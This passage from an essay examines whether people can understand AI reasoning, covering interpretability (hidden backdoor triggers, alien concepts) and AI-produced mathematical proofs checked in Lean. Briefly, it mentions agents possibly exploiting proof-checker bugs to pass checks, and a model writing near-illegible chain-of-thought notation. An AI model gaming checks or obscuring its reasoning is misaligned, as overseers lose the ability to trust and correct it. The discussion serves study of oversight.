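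A model may be unable to describe some information at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger trained into a model to change its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other tools can detect it. Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), suggests that this could apply to much of what a model does. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's research, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". Similarly, people can't say how they recognise a face. Automatic processing needn't involve alien concepts, but if a model had some, asking it to describe its thoughts might not reveal them.

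### Whether networks become clearer and then more alien

The labelling problem will be more or less serious depending on how a network's concepts change as it gets stronger. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reported a conjecture about this by Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research. Olah suggested that very simple models are easy to understand, and that somewhat stronger ones are harder because they can form only confused versions of the concepts they need. As models approach human ability, their concepts would become crisp and resemble ours, so the models would become easier to understand again. Past that point they would form better concepts than ours, which would look increasingly alien.

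Recent work suggests that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and uses neurons directly to trace circuits.

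If these results hold up, researchers may be able to skip the learned dictionary and the errors it introduces. However, the results are slightly weaker than they sound, because a single neuron can still represent two unrelated concepts. Cammarata counts a neuron that signals French text when positive and a closing bracket when negative as having two clear functions. The neuron for cats' faces and car fronts could pass Anthropic's test, as long as it never contributed both concepts to the same output.

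They are also a poor test of Olah's conjecture, which is about how clarity changes as models get stronger. Cammarata's estimate comes from one model, so it can't show whether weaker models are more confused. It also can't show whether stronger ones will be more alien, because a neuron can have a single job that no human word describes, such as responding only to one of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas.

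The best evidence for the alien stage comes from games, where programs are already far stronger than people. The measure of threats became easier and then harder to find in AlphaZero's network, which fits Olah's prediction. But it may have become harder to find simply because the later layers were choosing a move.

The explanations from Anthropic's autoencoders captured less of the variation in Opus 4.6's activations than in those of two smaller Claude models, which might mean that more of what happens in a stronger model is hard to put into English. Yet the explanations for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of whether they contained useful information. The researchers also used a different amount of training for each model, so neither result is good evidence about the effect of a model's strength.

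For a better test, researchers could take a series of models from weak to superhuman, collect features from each in the same way, and measure how well people can predict the features' activity from short descriptions. If Olah is right, the predictions should improve and then get worse as the models get stronger. Researchers would have to test each subject separately, because a model can be far beyond people in one and behind them in another. The same network could, for example, have crisp, familiar concepts for cooking but alien ones for number theory.

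## When a result can be checked but its reasoning is not understood

In late 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including some in number theory. A proof sets out its reasoning in full, and a computer can check it without understanding it. Mathematics is therefore the best current test of whether people can follow reasoning they couldn't have produced. Computers were producing correct results without usable reasons long before this, in chess and in the four-color map problem.

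### Chess endings and the four colour theorem

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Published tables cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

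Anyone can understand this procedure, but the only reason it provides for a move is the list of cases. Some wins take more than 500 moves, and experts can see no plan in most of them. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves of one very long win no better than a beginner does. People can learn some of the shorter endings. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne failed to win with a queen against a rook defended by a tablebase, because it made moves that no human defender would have chosen. He studied the ending and won a second game just within the 50 moves allowed. The longest wins may have no explanation much shorter than the table itself.

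According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that there can't be a smallest exception. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contained a country with only three neighbours. Without that country, the map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving the fourth for the missing country. So the smallest exception can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken listed nearly 1,500 more complicated arrangements and showed that a smallest exception would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to rule them out in a similar way.

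In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and understand it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof. He concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly on experimental evidence that the computer had worked, and that accepting the proof changed what counts as a proof. He imagined Martians whose brilliant mathematician, Simon, at first publishes proofs that others can follow. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

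Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof in order to check it, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof, and that a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) added that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and trusted that whoever did them had made no mistakes. The theorem's history gives these replies some support. An earlier proof, from 1879, was easy to survey, but it took people 11 years to notice that it was wrong. Mathematicians have since proved the theorem again in a form that a computer can check down to the axioms, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

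The replies give reasons to believe the theorem, but they don't explain why four colours are enough. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and reuse. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce logical proofs that come with no intelligible version. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that such a proof answers a question without really solving the problem. That conclusion depends partly on how "solving" is defined, but the distinction is useful for describing what people have gained from each of the recent results.

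### What a proof checker guarantees

Most of these results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing exact statements of theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales.

If the kernel works correctly, a successful check guarantees that the statement in the code is true, but it may not be the statement people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks right but is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The opposite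 mistake is more dangerous because it could make a hard theorem trivially easy to prove. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents tiny files that seem to prove absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them misuse definitions or types and pass every automated check, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

Reading the definitions can be hard work. On Xena, Buzzard discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the exceptional cases.

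The code may also prove something different from the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. In such a case, someone who reads the paper may understand an argument that no machine has checked.

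The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Mathematicians therefore run important proofs through several independently written checkers. One of these, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Some people worried that AI agents would exploit bugs instead of proving theorems, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

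### A five-page counterexample

In December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving all the points of a space at once. For example, one operator on a flat plane doubles every horizontal distance. Points on the horizontal axis stay on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with any finite number of dimensions above one, every operator has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space and larger than a single point. The problem asks whether the same is true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles behave much as in ordinary geometry. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace.

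Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. At least a few people therefore understood the argument before its release, although they work for the company that made Claude. Go Check Yourself also ran the Lean proof through three checkers and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians had found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces decades earlier, so a correct proof about those would not have been new.

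The audit describes Claude's operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. Shifts are standard examples in this field, so specialists may find the construction fairly familiar. It is too early to know, because the wider mathematical community had not yet judged the result when Antipov (2026) covered it in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

Counterexamples are often easier to follow than other proofs because they need only one object that breaks a rule. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result. But people can confirm that an object breaks a rule without learning why the rule fails.

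### The cost of multiplying matrices

The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Researchers later lowered it to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 for the standard method.

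OpenAI posted the faster method in early October. On 27 October the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published his own explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) mentions an independent version by Rafael Pass. Shpilka explained the argument and turned it into an explicit algorithm, so an expert could presumably understand its main ideas within about three weeks.

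The proof that no method can do better is newer. OpenAI released it on 24 November in a 111-page paper, with a partial machine-checked proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a similar explanation of this part yet.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It can be stated using a sum that includes the natural logarithm of p for every power of a prime p up to some number X. When X is 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. The sum stays close to X as X grows. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the difference between the sum and X never gets much larger than √X, apart from a factor that grows far more slowly.

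On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had no accompanying paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted the proof. One of these checkers takes 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Mathlib's statement fits on a few lines and uses definitions that experts had already examined.

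Mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was right, but they didn't know how it worked. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge put the length of written versions at about 60,000 pages and said his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day would take about 16 years.

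Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes one central idea, which comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. If each zero has multiplicity five, meaning that the polynomial and its first four derivatives are all zero at that point, the polynomial has at most 20 zeros. So mathematicians can show that a set of points is small by constructing a polynomial of low degree, not zero everywhere, that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point in the set.

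This doesn't carry over directly to the primes, because there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added that it could hardly have been anything else. He had started from a simpler problem and guided the work to the right setting, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

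So far the proof looks more like an extraordinary combination of human ideas than a departure from them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that on a very early look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in two established areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But this impression rests on a short sketch and a first look at the code, and the remaining thousands of pages could contain ideas that are harder to trace to existing work.

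In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' move 37 moment. The comparison only partly fits, because the commentators on move 37 couldn't even tell whether it was a good move.

### How much of the difficulty is presentation

The amount of code says little about how strange the reasoning is. These figures, mostly from Hales, put it in context:

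| Theorem | How the formal proof was made | Lines of code | Had people already found a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | By people, in about 20 work-years | 500,000 | Yes, though it was hard to check |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | By AI | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | Yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | By AI, in 11 days | 13 million | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | By Claude, working with Alpöge | 17.4 million | No |

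Number theorists have understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, yet its formal version is almost as long as the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Much of the code in both presumably establishes background theory that Mathlib lacks. Alpöge also says that he did not try to keep the proof short and that most of it is probably unnecessary.

Tao's post compares three AI-assisted results that Alpöge and his collaborators announced on the same day. One, about the Euler equations for fluids, has a proof that people can read. Another, about the Navier–Stokes equations, has a paper that is technically readable and follows a strategy experts expected, but it still needs to be written up properly. The third, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, exists only in Lean. Mathematicians used AI heavily for all three, so using AI doesn't by itself make a proof unreadable.

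A blogger quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) complained that most or all of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard to read, even for experts. A colleague of the blogger then asked Claude for a better version of one paper and got it. This suggests that the papers are hard to read partly because too little effort went into writing them. That can't be the only reason, since Alpöge says he thought he couldn't produce a readable account of his proof anyway.

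Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining and simplifying results, and less for being first to prove them. McBurnett quotes his hope that each result will be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". In a post five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer to the problem has little direct use in predicting the weather, for example, and much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while solving it.

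### The search behind a readable proof

Even when people understand a finished proof, they may not be able to follow the reasoning that led to it. In August 2026 a research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6 percent. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a concise version for experts. According to Scientific American, Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work and coordinated 60 other copies of itself to vet its approaches.

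The short version leaves out those failures, just as mathematicians leave dead ends out of their papers, so its clarity doesn't show that anyone could have followed Claude's notes along the way. As the card puzzle showed, Claude Mythos 5 can fill its chain of thought with nearly illegible notation and then reply in normal language. Readable proofs are good evidence that people can understand a model's results, but weak evidence that its chain of thought is legible.

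### Decisions that no program can check

If the proof checker Lean verified an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could accept the result and spend years working out why it is true. Most advice can't be checked this way. Suppose an AI system recommends that a coastal town move 400 houses inland instead of building a sea wall. To check this as Lean checks a theorem, someone would first have to state exactly what it means for the plan to be best for the town, and the residents may disagree about that. Even if they agreed, the plan's success would depend on future storms and prices, which don't follow from axioms.

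Experience isn't a good substitute here. The rules of Go determine who won each game, and a weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. But the town will move its houses only once, may wait decades for the result, and will never see what would have happened with the wall. Another AI model could assess the argument, as the verifier does in prover-verifier games, but a persuasive mistake might fool it too.

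Many decisions can be checked only in part. Engineers can test a program and doctors can run a trial of a drug, but the program may fail on a case the tests left out, and the drug may have side effects that appear only after the trial. The less a check covers, the more people depend on being able to follow the reasoning. If they can't follow it, they have to take the rest on trust, as Tymoczko's Martians did with Simon's later proofs. The Martians, though, had at least been able to check his earlier ones.
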